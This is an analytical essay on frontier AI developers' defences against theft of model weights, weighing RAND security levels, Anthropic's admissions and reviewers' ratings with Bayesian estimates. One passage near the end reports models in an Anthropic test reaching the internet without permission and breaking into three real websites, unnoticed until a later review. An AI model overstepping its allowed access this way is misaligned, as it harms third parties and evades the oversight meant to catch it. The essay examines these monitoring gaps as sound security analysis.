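The number of people the standard leaves out affects the risk considerably. Suppose 200 of a developer's employees can reach systems that hold the weights, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of trying to steal them. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is 18 per cent. If another 300 people at cloud providers have similar access, the chance rises to 39 per cent. Anthropic has not published the actual numbers, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the insider risk its standard covers.

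The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may also help explain the reviewers' rating. RAND's SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a developer could fully meet ASL-3 with this exclusion and still fall just below SL3. A reviewer could work this out from published documents. However, the policy's and RAND's definitions of insiders may not match exactly. RAND's third class mainly concerns employees with little money or skill, and an insider trained by an intelligence service may belong in a higher class.

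### OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer meets the standard is an admission about its own security but only an opinion about OpenAI's and Google's, because Anthropic, like RAND, cannot inspect their internal systems. Anthropic also has a motive to include its competitors, because a shortcoming looks less serious if everyone shares it.

In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended protection roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, and SL2 for models with several other dangerous abilities. These recommendations, which apply to models that reach set thresholds, suggest that Google thinks SL2 is not enough for every future model, but they do not establish what level Google has reached.

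The people who rated OpenAI and Anthropic also consider the whole industry to be at a similar level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published months before the Financial Times article, described frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. A reviewer who assumes this and finds little public information about a company may give it the industry's rating.

### How much an admission is worth

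A company's statement that it cannot stop some attackers is stronger evidence about its security than its account of an attack it stopped, such as the 2024 phishing emails. Such a statement may worry customers and investors and encourage spies, so a company whose defences could resist a state's hackers would have little reason to make one.

Suppose an outsider gives Anthropic a 30 per cent chance of being able to withstand a targeted state operation. Suppose also that a company with this ability would publish such a statement 2 per cent of the time, and a company without it 40 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05, and the statement lowers the estimate from 30 per cent to 2 per cent. Blocking a known type of malware raised the same estimate for OpenAI only from 30 per cent to 32 per cent.

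The 2 per cent figure could be too low, since admissions can serve a company's interests. A warning gives some protection against lawsuits if a theft happens later. Declaring state attackers out of scope also lets Anthropic say that it complies with its policy without having a defence against them. The admission supports its case for government help as well. If a well-defended company would publish the statement 20 per cent of the time for reasons like these, the estimate falls only to 18 per cent.

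Even so, Anthropic's record makes the statement more credible. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed several things that it did not have to, as thezvi notes, and raised its rating of one risk from very low in February to low. The Next Web observed that a safety report correcting the previous one is uncommon. A company that publishes unflattering findings deserves somewhat more trust when it publishes reassuring ones, such as Anthropic's finding that the contractors who accessed Claude Mythos Preview did not take its weights.

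Judging companies by their admissions can favour the ones that make none. With the original figures, the estimate for a company that publishes no such statement would rise from 30 to 41 per cent. That would be reasonable only if weak companies often admitted their weaknesses. If just 5 per cent of them did, silence would raise the estimate to 31 per cent. An outsider should therefore not rank a quieter competitor above Anthropic just because Anthropic has described its weaknesses in more detail.

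### Agreement between the sources, and Anthropic's objection

The reviews, Anthropic's own report and the public cases suggest that these companies can stop many criminals but cannot be relied on to stop a determined government. Anthropic kept out the criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model, but Hacktron's three researchers reached OpenAI's private code. A state could assign far more people to the same target.

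The agreement provides less confirmation than it would if the three sources were independent. RAND's reviewers may have read Anthropic's August report and relied on it, and they surely knew about the public cases. Suppose the reviews alone would justify a likelihood ratio of 0.2. They would lower the 2 per cent estimate to below half a per cent if they were independent of Anthropic's admission, but the estimate should not change if the reviewers merely repeated that admission.

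Anthropic's objection matters most for the exact rating. A single known gap can rule out a level, but a developer reaches a level only if all the necessary controls work. Suppose SL3 required 20 controls and a reviewer could confirm 12 from outside. If each of the other eight had an independent 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that all eight worked would be 66 per cent. The reviewer could not say with confidence whether the developer was at SL3 or just below it, and an inspection could move the rating either way.

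The objection does little to weaken the conclusion that Anthropic is below SL4. That level requires protection against standard operations by leading state hackers, and Anthropic has said that it does not meet the bar for state attackers with novel zero-day chains. Some standard state operations use no new flaws, so its defences may stop part of what SL4 covers, but that would not be enough to claim the level. OpenAI's position is less certain, because its rating is based on reviewers who may not have seen inside the company and on public cases in which attackers did not reach the weights.

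The rating also covers only part of what a spy might want. Two days before the Financial Times article, the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies threatened widely used encryption. Such a discovery could be written down in a few pages, so limits on outgoing data, which make weights slow to steal, would hardly protect it. A company could protect its weights at SL3 and still lose the discovery to one employee with a phone.

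The reviewers also have no direct measure of how often Anthropic would notice an intruder. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving AI model. He points to a test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. Anthropic did not find three break-ins to real websites from that test until a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. These were failures in supervising a test rather than in the systems that guard the weights, but they are a reason to ask for detection figures.

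Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by letting RAND or another outside reviewer examine its security. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems, according to The Jerusalem Post. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The Trust did not request one for the August report.
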